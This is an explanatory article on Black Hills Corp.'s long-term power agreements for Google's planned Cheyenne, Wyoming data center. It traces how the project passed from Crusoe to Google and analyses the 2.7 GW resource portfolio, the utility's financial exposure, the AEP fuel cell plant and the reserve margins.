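# The Black Hills power agreement for Google's data center in Cheyenne, Wyoming

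## The October 2026 agreement and the companies behind it

On 6 October 2026, Black Hills Corp., a utility based in Rapid City, South Dakota, announced that it had signed long-term agreements to supply electricity to a data center that Google plans to build near Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming. A data center is a complex of buildings full of computers, and the largest new ones use as much power as a city. The agreements run through 2048, according to Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW of power capacity* (2026), which summarizes the company's press release. The project needs power resources with a combined capacity of about 2.7 gigawatts (GW), and its demand will grow between 2027 and 2030.

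Black Hills plans to spend $1.8 billion on new gas-fired power generation for the site, as Pattanaik (2026), in *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre*, reported the next day. It will not be the only supplier, since Google has also named the energy company Tallgrass and the utility American Electric Power (AEP). Investors liked the news: Black Hills joined the list of top gainers on the New York Stock Exchange on 7 October, as Investorideas Newswire (2026) noted in *Energy Stock Black Hills Corp.*

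These headline terms include no price, no minimum payment and no rules for ending the contracts early. Those omissions matter because of how utilities recover their costs.

The 2.7 GW figure describes the resource portfolio, which is all the plants, storage and purchase contracts lined up to serve the data center. The load, the power the data center draws at a given moment, can be much smaller, because plants break down and need maintenance, so a customer that must never lose power needs spare plants. On 10 June 2026, Black Hills Corp. (2026) still described the Cheyenne project as a 1.8 GW data center, in the same release that confirmed the departure of the project's developer, Crusoe. If the load is still about 1.8 GW, the portfolio is about 50% larger than the load.

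*Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center* (Ehsan, 2026) cites site-plan reporting that puts the campus itself at 2.7 GW, which would leave the portfolio with no margin. It seems more likely that 2.7 GW is the size of the portfolio alone, since Black Hills used the figure for the portfolio and a utility would be unlikely to plan to serve a load this large without reserves. But the headline terms give no separate figure for the load, so 1.8 GW remains an inference from the June release.

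### The companies

Black Hills Corp. is a mid-sized utility group that says it serves 1.37 million natural gas and electric customers in eight states, from Montana to Arkansas. When it announced the Google agreement, it was merging with another regional utility, NorthWestern Energy. By late November, the trade press was calling the parent company Bright Horizon.

Cheyenne Light, Fuel and Power, a much smaller company within the group, will deliver the power. It is the regulated electric utility for the Cheyenne area and does business as Black Hills Energy (Black Hills Corp., 2024), the brand on its trucks and bills. Coverage of the deal uses both of these names, as well as that of the publicly traded parent, Black Hills Corp.

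Google belongs to Alphabet and, besides its search engine and advertising business, rents out computing power through Google Cloud. The Cheyenne site will be its first data center in Wyoming, a $17 billion investment according to *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026). Alphabet is far larger than Black Hills. Ehsan reports that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.36 billion. At that rate, it takes Alphabet a little over three days to spend the $1.8 billion that Black Hills plans to invest in new gas-fired generation for the site.

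That gap both protects Black Hills and exposes it to risk. A customer with Alphabet's finances is very unlikely to default on its electricity bill, but it could also cancel or shrink the project with little harm to itself. Black Hills would be hurt far more than Google, so it matters what the contracts require Google to pay if it changes its plans.

### How a regulated monopoly utility works

A household in Cheyenne cannot choose its electric company. Power lines are expensive, and a second set on the same street would mostly waste money, so states usually give one utility the sole right to serve an area. In return, the utility must serve the customers in its territory on published terms and charge only the rates that a state commission approves.

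In Wyoming that body is the Public Service Commission, which has three members appointed by the governor. It approves the utility's tariffs (the published schedules of rates and conditions), reviews the costs behind them, and decides whether to let a utility build a major facility by granting a certificate of public convenience and necessity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates most wholesale power sales and interstate transmission.

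To set rates, a commission first works out how much money the utility needs to collect in a year. The standard formula is:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs, and the utility charges customers for them without adding a profit. Depreciation charges repay the cost of each plant and power line over its useful life. The rate base is the value of the utility's investments that customers have not yet paid back, and shareholders' profit comes from the return on it. A regulated utility therefore earns money mainly by building things rather than by selling electricity, so a new customer that needs a lot of new equipment appeals to utility investors.

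Suppose a utility builds a plant for $100 million, the commission spreads the cost over 40 years, and the allowed return is 7%. In the first year, customers pay $2.5 million for depreciation and $7 million for the utility's return, plus fuel, wages and taxes. After 20 years they have paid back half the plant's cost, so the rate base has fallen to $50 million and the annual return to $3.5 million.

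Suppose the plant served one large customer, and that customer leaves at the end of year 20, when the utility still has $50 million to recover. The industry calls this a stranded cost. Either the departing customer must cover it with an exit payment, the utility's shareholders must take a loss, or everyone else in the territory must pay higher rates. The problem hardly arises with ordinary customers, because when one family moves out another moves in, but it becomes serious when a single customer is larger than all the others together.

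The timing in the Google case is similar to that in the example. Service from 2027 to 2048 lasts a little over 20 years, while gas plants often run for 30 years or more. A contract can require the customer to pay off the plant faster, or the utility can count on finding another buyer in 2049. Cheyenne Light serves very large customers through individual contracts under its Large Power Contract Service tariff, so how the plant's cost is recovered depends on the contract rather than on ordinary household rates.

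### Capacity and energy

News reports nearly always give the size of data centers in gigawatts, while electricity bills use kilowatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is a rate, like the flow of water from a tap, while a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is an amount, like the water in the bucket. A 1 GW plant running at full output produces 1 GWh in an hour and 8,760 GWh in a year, which has 8,760 hours.

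Capacity is the most a plant can deliver at one moment, and energy is what it delivers over time. A portfolio of 2.7 GW could in theory produce about 23,650 GWh a year, but actual output will be lower because part of the portfolio stands in reserve and no plant runs without interruption. The data center's load gives a better estimate of consumption. If the load peaks at 1.8 GW and averages 85% of that over the year (an assumption, but a reasonable one for computers that run day and night), the data center will use about 13,400 GWh annually. That is roughly as much as 1.3 million average American homes use, and Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people.

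Unlike a data center, households use a lot of power on a hot afternoon or a cold evening and little at four in the morning, so their average demand is well below their peak. A data center therefore adds more to a utility's energy sales than a comparison of peaks suggests. Cheyenne Light's record peak is 439 MW. If its average load were 65% of that (again an assumption), it would deliver about 2,500 GWh a year. A 1.8 GW data center would have about four times the existing system's peak demand and, on these assumptions, use more than five times as much energy.

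The distinction also explains how power contracts divide the bill. Capacity costs, such as the cost of building a plant, depend on the highest load the utility must be ready to serve, and they stay the same whether the plant runs or stands idle. Fuel costs depend on how much energy the plant produces. If a customer paid only for the kilowatt-hours it used, and used less than planned, its payments would not cover the cost of the plant built for it. Contracts with very large customers therefore often set a minimum payment.

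### The terms without public figures

The most obvious omission from the headline terms is the price. Without it, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Google will pay more or less for power than Cheyenne Light's other customers, or how the price is split between plants and fuel. Companies tend to keep such numbers private, and state commissions often let utilities file individually negotiated contracts under seal. The omission is therefore fairly normal and is weak evidence of whether the deal is good.

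The minimum payment matters more for the risk. Another supply contract for the same site includes a strong one. AEP will own most of a fuel cell plant in Cheyenne, and Ehsan reports that it will sell the output to Google under a 20-year take-or-pay contract, which obliges Google to pay whether or not it uses the power. That contract is no evidence of what the Black Hills agreements contain, since a different seller negotiated it for a different kind of plant. But Black Hills may well have secured something similar, because it would be odd for a utility to commit $1.8 billion to one customer without such protection.

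In early November, Google pledged to pay for 100% of the power used at the Wyoming data center, Ehsan writes. Taken literally, the pledge covers only the power Google consumes. A minimum payment matters if demand for computing falls short, the buildings fill up slowly and Google uses much less than 2.7 GW of plants could supply. The pledge does not settle who would pay for the unused power in that case.

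How well a contract through 2048 protects Black Hills depends on the terms for leaving early. If Google could leave in 2035 by giving notice and paying a small fee, the contract would in effect be a much shorter one with an option to extend. If leaving meant paying off every plant that Black Hills had built for the site, the 2048 date would be close to a guarantee. Black Hills also has to order turbines and start construction before most of the load exists, so it may be most exposed around 2029, when it will have spent much of its money and Google's demand will still be growing.

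### A small utility with very large customers

Cheyenne Light's record peak load is 439 MW, according to *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout* (Howland, 2026). The portfolio for Google is about six times that, but this ratio somewhat overstates the difference because it compares plant capacity with load. The June load figure of 1.8 GW is about four times the record peak.

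In May 2026 Black Hills Corp. (2026) reported a new all-time peak of 393 MW for its Wyoming electric utility, 4% above the 2025 peak. Later that year the peak reached 439 MW, nearly 12% higher. Few American utilities of any size grew this fast in the two decades before the data center boom. A July slide deck by Schlachter (2026), who manages western markets policy at Black Hills, puts the peak at around 300 MW, which may be an older number or one that leaves out some of the large customers.

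Data centers came to Cheyenne more than ten years ago, starting with Microsoft's, and Black Hills designed its tariff for large loads in response, according to Cowboy State Daily's *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge Of Power-Hungry Wyoming Data Centers* (2026). For most of that time, the utility built little for Microsoft. It bought electricity on the wholesale market and passed it on, which Black Hills says spared its existing customers any extra cost. The company has an interest in making that claim, but the mechanism is plausible, because a utility that builds no plant for a customer isn't left with an unused one if the customer leaves.

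Meta followed in July 2024 with plans for its own Cheyenne data center. In October 2025 the developer Related Digital (2025) broke ground on a 302 MW campus whose first tenant will be CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI work. Black Hills will supply the initial phase. At full size, the campus could draw more than two thirds as much power as the whole Cheyenne Light system did at its record peak, but it is still small compared with Google's.

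The old method of buying power on the market is unreliable for loads of this size. A few hundred megawatts may be for sale in the region at most hours, but nobody can count on finding 1.8 GW there every hour for 20 years. Cowboy State Daily reports that large data centers are now expected to build or contract for their own dispatchable power on site, from plants that operators can turn up or down on demand. This generation is expected to become part of the wider grid eventually. The Google project follows that pattern, and it exposes Black Hills to a construction risk that the early Microsoft business mostly avoided.

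On 25 November 2026 Howland reported that Cheyenne Light had secured new data center deals with Microsoft. He also reported that the company had 3 GW of possible business in its near-term pipeline and another 2.5 GW of emerging opportunities. The total of 5.5 GW is more than twelve times the record peak.

Utilities differ in which prospective customers they count in their pipelines, and some include every developer who has contacted them. Black Hills Corp. told investors before the Google announcement that it counts only demand that is under a non-disclosure agreement and in active negotiation. Black Hills Corp. (2025) reported in its third-quarter results that the pipeline, counted this way, grew from more than 1 GW to more than 3 GW in late 2025. The 2.5 GW of emerging opportunities probably belongs to a looser category. In the same remarks, the company mentioned potential business beyond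 its 3 GW pipeline, and its main example was Microsoft's purchase of more than 3,000 acres in Cheyenne for future expansion.

Google's project is very likely already included in the 3 GW, so adding it to that total would count it twice. Schlachter's slides from July break the growth into 600 MW by 2030 and 2.5 GW "in progress", which together make about 3 GW, and Black Hills told investors that the part still under negotiation included the 1.8 GW data center. The 2.5 GW in the July slides refers to projects under negotiation, including Google's, while the 2.5 GW in the November figures refers to prospects beyond the near-term 3 GW.

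If Google's load is 1.8 GW, a single customer accounts for more than half of Black Hills' near-term pipeline, and the company's growth plans depend heavily on one project. That project had already lost one developer before Google's name became public.

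## How the Cheyenne project passed from Crusoe to Google

Crusoe, the developer that left, is a Denver company that builds data centers and rents out computing power for AI work. In July 2025, Crusoe and Tallgrass, a pipeline company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, announced that they would build an AI campus about eight miles south of Cheyenne. Crusoe would develop the data center and Tallgrass the power plants next to it. Wyoming Public Media's *Cheyenne mayor welcomes 1.8 gigawatt data center* (2025) reported that the campus would draw an estimated 1.8 GW. AP News' *Cheyenne to host massive AI data center* (2025) reported that it might later grow to as much as five times that size, and the developers gave 10 GW as the upper limit. Jean's *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* (2026) pointed out that all of Wyoming's existing power plants can produce only slightly more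 than that.

Only a few companies, which the industry calls hyperscalers, can fill a 1.8 GW campus with computers. The best known are Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Crusoe and Tallgrass went ahead with the project without naming a tenant. Laramie County rezoned the land in October 2025 and approved the site plans in January 2026, according to measuredai, a newsletter that pieces together details of data center projects from public filings.

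### The April reservation

Cheyenne Light made its first commitments while Crusoe was still the developer. In January 2026 it applied to the state for permission to build a substation for the campus. On 22 April it signed an agreement with the future customer to reserve generation equipment. Black Hills Corp. (2026) told investors about the reservation two weeks later, describing the customer only as a prospective data center customer. The customer had already paid $201 million in refundable contributions, and the two sides were still negotiating "several additional definitive agreements".

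A large gas turbine can take years to arrive after it is ordered, and the manufacturer collects payments at milestones along the way. A utility that waits for a signed supply contract before ordering may lose its place in the queue and miss the date its customer wants, but ordering first may leave it with turbines and no customer. Under the April agreement, the customer provided the cash for the milestone payments while negotiations continued.

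By 30 June the customer had advanced $285 million, and a July amendment raised the ceiling to $377 million, as measuredai found in the company's filings. Asked whether the reserved equipment covered the campus's full 1.8 GW, Black Hills chief executive Linn Evans said it did not. The equipment probably went toward the $1.8 billion of gas-fired generation that Black Hills announced in October. If so, the July ceiling was about a fifth of the eventual budget.

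### Crusoe's exit

On 9 June 2026 Crusoe announced that it had almost 5 GW of AI capacity under contract. That total did not include the Wyoming campus, where Crusoe said it had "paused its development activities" at its customer's request.

The next morning, Black Hills Corp. contradicted this, writing that the project "has not been paused", that Crusoe was no longer the development partner, and that the utility was working directly with the customer. Both statements can be literally true, since Crusoe was describing its own work and Black Hills the whole project. But "paused" suggests that Crusoe might come back, which was already unlikely by then. The construction firm DPR's stormwater permit for the data center had ended on 8 June and was not replaced. On 14 May, the county's planning director had already told a public hearing that his office had met with Google the week before.

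Press accounts differ on why the project changed hands. Bloomberg, as cited by measuredai, reported on 11 June that Google had raised concerns about costs and the timetable under Crusoe, and that Crusoe had been "pushed aside". *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (Collins, 2026) reports in its headline that Crusoe had failed to win customers including Google, but the summary below reports that Google pressed Crusoe to stop. It is therefore unclear whether Google was ever Crusoe's customer in the full sense. Most likely, Google wanted the site but never signed a final contract with Crusoe for it, which would explain why Crusoe could write of "our customer" and still leave Wyoming out of its contracted total.

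The complaint about the timetable is plausible. In February, Black Hills management expected service to begin in the first quarter of 2027. In its June release, the company gave a start date of early 2028, about a year later, but said the project was progressing as planned. It isn't clear how much of the delay Crusoe caused.

### Google takes over

On 30 June Google filed a new site plan with Laramie County that listed a wholly owned subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings LLC, as the data center's developer and owner. On 8 July the county commissioners told residents that Crusoe had withdrawn and that Project Jade was now called Project Tembo. The trade press reported the change within a week, for example in *Google Revealed As Customer Behind 2.7GW Data Center Campus Near Cheyenne, Wyoming* (Oladimeji, 2026).

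Google's planned campus is smaller than Crusoe's, with four data center buildings instead of five and about 3.1 million square feet of floor space instead of 4 million. The county also cut its estimate of the data center's peak construction workforce from 5,000 to 2,500. The load does not seem to have shrunk, because Black Hills was still describing a 1.8 GW data center in August.

Google remained cautious in public. On 5 August, more than three months after the reservation agreement and after hundreds of millions of dollars had changed hands, it petitioned to join a state rate case that would affect its costs. It wrote in the petition that it "is considering development of data center facilities in Cheyenne". *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД*, by the Russian trade journalist Авдеев (2026), reports that Google and Black Hills signed the final contracts in September.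 Black Hills announced them on 6 October.

Google made its own announcement on 5 November, presenting the campus as a $17 billion investment. Earlier that week, voters had decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry, according to Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026). It is unclear what the $17 billion includes. Reuters describes it as money that Google will invest. Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system* applies the figure to the project that Google is carrying out with its partners, so it might include some of their spending on power plants.

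The next day, Crusoe announced that Google had acquired its Wyoming site. It said this completed its "pre-development work" of choosing the site, obtaining government approvals and planning the power supply. The price is not public. This account of an orderly handover is hard to reconcile with the pause in June, because a company that has finished its job has no reason to pause it. But the account is partly true, since Google kept the location and the basic power plan, a mix of fuel cells, gas turbines and grid power. The two companies also did not fall out completely, as Crusoe is developing another campus for Google in Armstrong County, Texas.

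It is unclear exactly what Crusoe sold. In December 2025 the ranch that owned the land transferred it, including the lots under the data center, to a subsidiary of Tallgrass, and in August measuredai still listed Tallgrass as the owner. Google may have bought the lots from Tallgrass later, or Crusoe's "site" may have consisted of a lease, designs and development rights. In either case, Google controlled the project by the end of June, four months before Crusoe announced the sale.

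### One site with two names

Project Jade and Project Tembo are at the same site, the 1,375-acre Switchgrass Industrial Park along US Highway 85. The data center takes up 716 acres, and the other 659 are for the Cheyenne Power Hub, where Tallgrass is building its power plants. Black Hills will serve this site. The company used neither project name in its June release, but no other project near Cheyenne had a planned load of 1.8 GW and had just lost Crusoe as its developer.

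Tallgrass has been part of the project from the start, and its role did not change when Crusoe left. It owns the power hub's land and will own the gas turbines built there, and its pipeline will supply the gas. Google will own none of these plants. Under the plan Tallgrass filed with federal regulators in July, the power hub will sell all of its output to Black Hills, which will resell it to Google.

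Reuters lists Related Digital among Google's partners without explaining its role. The company is the data center arm of a real estate developer, and Crusoe's departure left Google without an outside developer for the buildings, so Related Digital has probably taken over some of that work. The company's campus for CoreWeave is a separate project, a $1.2 billion development on 115 acres in the Cheyenne Business Parkway, according to Saxena (2025).

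In July, Oladimeji put the size of the campus itself at 2.7 GW, but Авдеев confirms that the 2.7 GW portfolio includes reserve capacity.

The opposite error appeared after Google's announcement, when MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026) described the data center as a 702-megawatt facility. That figure is the capacity of the fuel cell plant that AEP will build to supply part of the power. *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google* (Patel, 2026) puts the plant's cost at $4 billion. If the data center drew only 702 MW, Google would be arranging almost four times as much capacity as it needed.

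### Commitments made before the contract

Cheyenne Light reserved the equipment eleven weeks before the county named Google as the new developer and about five months before the final contracts. During that time, the utility's main protection was the customer's cash, and how well it was protected depends on what "refundable" meant.

Utilities often ask a new customer for a contribution in aid of construction, which is money toward equipment that the utility will own. The utility keeps an ordinary contribution, but a refundable one is closer to a loan, and Black Hills recorded the advances on its balance sheet as a short-term liability. The April agreement was meant to apply until the final contracts were in place and, after the July amendment, was due to end on 31 August. If it ended without renewal, Black Hills expected to repay the money from its credit line, short-term loans and sales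 of new shares.

In that case, Black Hills would have been left with turbine orders, no customer and a debt of up to $377 million, compared with net income of $131 million in the first quarter of 2026. It could probably have sold its place in the queue to another utility, since many companies wanted turbines in 2026, but it would have borne the risk of a low price. The advances spared Black Hills from financing the equipment early but did not fully protect it if the deal collapsed. AEP seems to have secured better terms for its fuel cells. Its chief financial officer said that if the project failed, AEP could transfer them to the customer at cost plus roughly 10%.

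Black Hills protected itself better in its choice of counterparty. In August Evans told investors that the company had insisted on negotiating with the hyperscaler "from essentially day 1", and that Crusoe's exit had not affected the talks. As chief executive he had reason to say so regardless, but the payments support his account. The customer's advances rose by $84 million between early May and the end of June, when Crusoe left. A reservation agreement with Crusoe would have been worth much less by then. Black Hills would have had to replace it with turbines already on order, and Google could have asked for better terms.

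The state approved the substation in May, before most people in Cheyenne knew who would use it. The direct risk to other ratepayers was small because the customer was paying for the substation, which cost about $20.5 million. But until the summer, residents did not know the name of the company behind the 1.8 GW load, so they could not check whether it could pay its bills.

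## What the 2.7 gigawatts consist of

Williams (2026), in *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant*, reports that Black Hills will provide Google with up to 590 MW from the ordinary grid and manage about 2.1 GW of contracted resources through a private microgrid, a local network of power plants and customers that can run separately from the main grid. This account is second-hand, but the two figures add up to about 2.69 GW, which is consistent with the 2.7 GW that Black Hills announced.

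The 590 MW alone is a third more than Cheyenne Light's record peak load. Keeping the other 2.1 GW on a microgrid means the utility doesn't have to carry several times its present load over its own lines.

The three suppliers that Google has named, Black Hills, Tallgrass and AEP, will all make their power from natural gas, according to Ehsan.

| Source | Owner | Technology | Capacity | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
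| Grid service | Black Hills | New gas-fired plants, probably with some market purchases | Up to 590 MW | Early 2028, by the company's June estimate |
| Tallgrass plants | Tallgrass | Gas turbines | About 1.4 GW (estimate) | No date in the announcements |
| AEP plant | Cheyenne Fuel Cell LLC, 92% AEP | Bloom fuel cells | 702 MW | Full service by December 2028 |
| Storage and renewables | None named | None named | None named | None named |

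The estimate for Tallgrass is the 2.1 GW minus AEP's 702 MW. It is based on the assumptions that the 2.1 GW includes AEP's plant and excludes Black Hills' own plants.

### Black Hills' plants and market purchases

Black Hills has budgeted $1.8 billion for its new plants but has not stated their capacity. Whether they count toward the 2.1 GW or the 590 MW therefore depends on what the company means by "contracted resources". *Demand and Distributed Energy Market Integration* (Schlachter, 2026) divides the power for large customers into market energy, contracted resources and utility-owned resources. If Black Hills used the term the same way in October, its own plants are not part of the 2.1 GW and instead support the 590 MW of grid service.

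Market purchases could cover some of the 590 MW, but probably not most of it. Black Hills Corp. told investors in its third-quarter 2025 remarks that it could serve about 500 MW of large loads through 2029 with market energy and very little new investment. It expected to need more generation above that level. The 500 MW has to cover every data center in the territory, including those of Microsoft, Meta and CoreWeave, which are already there or coming.

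A new 590 MW plant would be a big step for the company. One of the major projects in its capital plan at the time was Lange II, a 99 MW plant in South Dakota about one-sixth that size.

The named sources include no wind farms, solar parks or batteries. Google may add renewable energy later, since Black Hills Energy advertises access to it as a benefit of its large-customer tariff. Batteries seem more likely, because thousands of AI chips can start or stop work at the same moment, and gas plants are slow to respond to such changes in demand. But the batteries could just as well be installed inside the data center, where they would not count as part of the portfolio.

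### Whether the AEP and Tallgrass plants count toward the total

None of the companies has said outright which plants make up the 2.1 GW. That figure almost certainly includes Tallgrass's turbines, which are contracted resources because Black Hills will buy and resell their entire output.

It is less clear whether the 2.7 GW includes AEP's fuel cell plant, because AEP has its own contract with Google. Williams also writes that Black Hills stresses that the two arrangements have separate contracts and ownership. The fuel cells might therefore be in addition to the 2.7 GW, which would give Google about 3.4 GW in total.

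The fuel cells are probably included in the 2.7 GW. Enerdata's summary of Black Hills' announcement gives that figure as the total resource portfolio the project will require, and it would be odd to leave out a plant that sells all its power to the project. Black Hills can also manage a plant on the microgrid without buying its power. If the load is 1.8 GW, adding the fuel cells to the 2.7 GW would bring the portfolio to 3.4 GW, almost twice what Google needs, at a time when generating equipment is scarce. If the fuel cells are additional, Tallgrass or another supplier has to provide about 2.1 GW instead of 1.4 GW.

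### Testing the 1.8 GW figure

In June, Black Hills Corp. wrote of a "1.8-gigawatt data center project", which could in principle describe the power plants' capacity instead of the data center's load. The company's pipeline included the 1.8 GW project, which is better evidence that the figure describes load. The pipeline counts only customers' demand, as chief executive Linn Evans reminded investors in May (MarketBeat transcript, 2026).

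The 2.5 GW that Black Hills had in progress in July included Google, so a load of 2.7 GW would not have fit within it. The load could have grown since then, but in late November Howland still put the near-term pipeline at 3 GW. Subtracting the 600 MW expected from other growth leaves about 2.4 GW.

The floor plans are weaker evidence. Google's four buildings have about 3.1 million square feet, so a load of 1.8 GW would mean 580 watts per square foot and a load of 2.7 GW would mean 870. Crusoe's larger design for the same site came to 450. New AI chips use so much power in a small space that either of Google's figures is possible, but the lower one is closer to Crusoe's.

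ServerNews' *Google заключила 20-летний договор на закупку 702 МВт энергии топливных элементов Bloom* (2026), however, repeats 2.7 GW as the size of the data center itself. The trade press had published the figure by July, so it did not come from a misreading of Black Hills' October release, but it may still be the capacity of the planned power supply. Google's announcement did not give the data center's size.

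The load is very likely 1.8 GW, though it is not certain what that figure includes. A utility normally counts everything that passes through the meter, including cooling and electrical losses. If the figure covered only the computers, cooling and losses might add another 10%, and the portfolio would be about 1.4 times the load instead of 1.5.

If the campus ran at 1.8 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 15,768 GWh, or about 15.8 terawatt-hours (TWh). The world's data centers used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. The campus's use would equal 3.3% of that total. At the average load of 85% assumed earlier, it would use 13.4 TWh, or 2.8%. The world total will be a good deal higher by the time the campus is full.

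### Why the portfolio is larger than the load

An AI campus on a microgrid needs spare capacity because, unlike a city, it cannot draw power from hundreds of other plants when one breaks down. A simplified example shows roughly how much. Suppose the data center needs a constant 1,800 MW from identical 100 MW units, each out of order 5% of the time, independently of the others. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that too few units are working.

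| Units | Total capacity | Time short of power per year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,800 MW | 5,280 hours |
| 20 | 2,000 MW | 661 hours |
| 22 | 2,200 MW | 35 hours |
| 24 | 2,400 MW | 1.1 hours |
| 25 | 2,500 MW | 10 minutes |

With no spare units, the data center would be short of power 60% of the time, since all 18 have to work at once. Planned maintenance requires more spares than breakdowns alone. If the operators always have two units out of service for maintenance, they need 27 to keep 25 ready, and 27 units of 100 MW make 2.7 GW. The exact match with Google's number is partly luck, because the unit size and the outage rate are assumptions. But a margin of 50% is about what one would expect for a customer that tolerates only minutes of interruption.

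The weak point is the assumption that generators fail independently. In February 2021, a cold spell in Texas cut off gas supplies and froze equipment at many plants on the same day, and spare units do little good if they fail along with the rest. Google could lose AEP's entire plant and still have about 2 GW, but if Tallgrass's turbines all stopped, only about 1.3 GW would remain, half a gigawatt less than the data center needs. A failure of the gas supply might stop the turbines and the fuel cells at once, leaving the data center with at most the 590 MW from the grid, about a third of its load.

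Black Hills Energy's large-customer tariff also requires some of the reserve, because customers must have on-site generation for reliability and backup. Google will own none of the plants, so it presumably meets this requirement by contract, an option that Cowboy State Daily mentions.

Altitude reduces the margin further. A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to turn its blades, so its power depends on the mass of air passing through it. Cheyenne lies at about 6,000 feet, where air pressure is about 80% of its sea-level value. At the same temperature, the air there is about a fifth less dense, and a turbine produces roughly a fifth less power. Hot weather thins the air further, so turbines produce the least power on summer afternoons, when the data center needs the most cooling.

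Manufacturers usually rate turbines for sea level and 59°F. If Tallgrass's estimated 1.4 GW is such a rating, its turbines would deliver only about 1.1 GW in Cheyenne's thinner air. The whole portfolio would total 2.4 GW, and the margin over the load would be 34%. Fuel cells should lose less output, because their blowers can compensate for much of the effect of thin air. If Tallgrass has already allowed for the altitude, the margin is the full 50%.

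### How much capacity $1.8 billion buys

Black Hills cannot be paying for the whole portfolio, because its $1.8 billion would come to only $667 per kilowatt across 2.7 GW. Howland (2026), in *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW of Mainspring linear*, puts the cost of AEP's 702 MW fuel cell plant at about $4 billion, or roughly $5,700 per kilowatt, which is more than eight times as much.

Black Hills has not announced a price per kilowatt for its own plants. The first three prices below are assumptions meant to bracket the cost of a new gas plant in the United States, and the last is AEP's.

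| Price per kW | Capacity for $1.8 billion | Needed from others | Needed besides AEP's plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 900 MW | 1.8 GW | 1.1 GW |
| $2,500 | 720 MW | 2.0 GW | 1.3 GW |
| $3,000 | 600 MW | 2.1 GW | 1.4 GW |
| $5,700 | 316 MW | 2.4 GW | 1.7 GW |

At any of these prices, other companies have to provide at least two thirds of the portfolio, and AEP's plant covers well under half of that share. Tallgrass has to provide most of the rest, so it is probably the largest supplier, although the press has written far more about the other two.

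The budget fits the 590 MW of grid service quite well. If it buys exactly that much capacity, the price is about $3,050 per kilowatt. To deliver 590 MW at Cheyenne's altitude, Black Hills would need turbines rated at about 740 MW at sea level, and the price per kilowatt of that rating is about $2,440. Both prices are believable for a utility that ordered in 2026, when many others wanted the same turbines. This further suggests that Black Hills' plants would supply the grid service, though a budget alone can't prove it.

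Tallgrass has not given a budget either. At $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, 1.4 GW of turbines would cost $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion. Adding the $1.8 billion from Black Hills and AEP's $4 billion brings the total to between $8.6 billion and $10 billion for power plants to serve a single customer.

### The fuel cell plant

AEP, based in Columbus, Ohio, will own its plant through a separate company, Cheyenne Fuel Cell LLC. AEP holds 92% of the shares, and funds advised by the investment firm Basalt Infrastructure Partners hold the other 8%. ServerNews gives the $4 billion as the cost of the whole project, while dpa-AFX's *American Electric Power To Build $4 Bln Google Fuel Cell Project* (2026) describes it as AEP's own investment. If AEP's 92% alone comes to $4 billion, the plant costs about $4.35 billion, or $6,200 per kilowatt.

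The cells come from Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer. In a Bloom cell, a thin ceramic sheet called the electrolyte separates air on one side from fuel on the other, at a temperature of several hundred degrees Celsius. Such devices are called solid oxide fuel cells. On the air side, oxygen molecules pick up electrons and become charged ions:

O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻

The hot ceramic lets these ions through but blocks electrons. On the fuel side, steam first breaks natural gas, which is mostly methane, into hydrogen and carbon monoxide:

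CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

The oxygen ions then combine with both products and release their electrons:

H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻

The electrons cannot go back through the ceramic, so they return to the air side through a wire, and this flow is the electric current. The process produces carbon dioxide and water, as burning methane does, but without a flame or a turbine. The fuel side contains almost no nitrogen from the air, which makes the carbon dioxide easier to capture.

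A single fuel cell produces less than one volt, so Bloom combines many cells into stacks, puts the stacks into cabinets, and converts their direct current into alternating current for the data center. A 702 MW plant has so many cabinets that losing one hardly affects its output. AEP can also switch on the first blocks while still installing others, which may be why its management expects the project to contribute to earnings in 2027, a year before full service.

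The cells can also run on hydrogen, but Data Center Dynamics' *Bloom Energy secures 1GW fuel cell supply deal with AEP* noted in 2024 that all of them were running on natural gas. Their stacks lose output with age, and the operator has to replace them every few years. Replacements could add a lot to the cost over 20 years, and it is unclear whether the $4 billion includes any.

In November 2024, AEP agreed to buy 100 MW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, with an option on another 900 MW. It wanted them for data centers and other large customers that needed power sooner than utilities could extend the grid, and did not have Google's campus in mind. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies doubted that AEP would ever take the full amount, Utility Dive reported. Bloom had installed a little more than 1.3 GW by the time of the agreement, so the Cheyenne plant is more than half as large as everything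 it had deployed by then.

On 8 January 2026 AEP disclosed that it had exercised a "substantial portion" of the option for about $2.65 billion, according to Reuters. It had also signed a 20-year contract to sell the entire output of a plant near Cheyenne to a customer it did not name. Holloway (2026), in *AEP to invest $4bn in Wyoming fuel cell project for Google*, connects that purchase to the plant AEP announced in October. The quantities are consistent with that connection, since 702 MW is 78% of the 900 MW option. On that basis, the fuel cells cost about $3,800 per kilowatt, and building the rest of the plant adds another $1,900.

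Google may have been the unnamed customer in January, or it may have later taken over a contract that someone else had negotiated. Crusoe was still the developer in January, and the contract depended on conditions that AEP expected to meet by the end of June. By October, Google was the buyer under a 20-year take-or-pay contract. If the 20 years begin with full service in December 2028, they end in December 2048, the same year that the agreements with Black Hills end.

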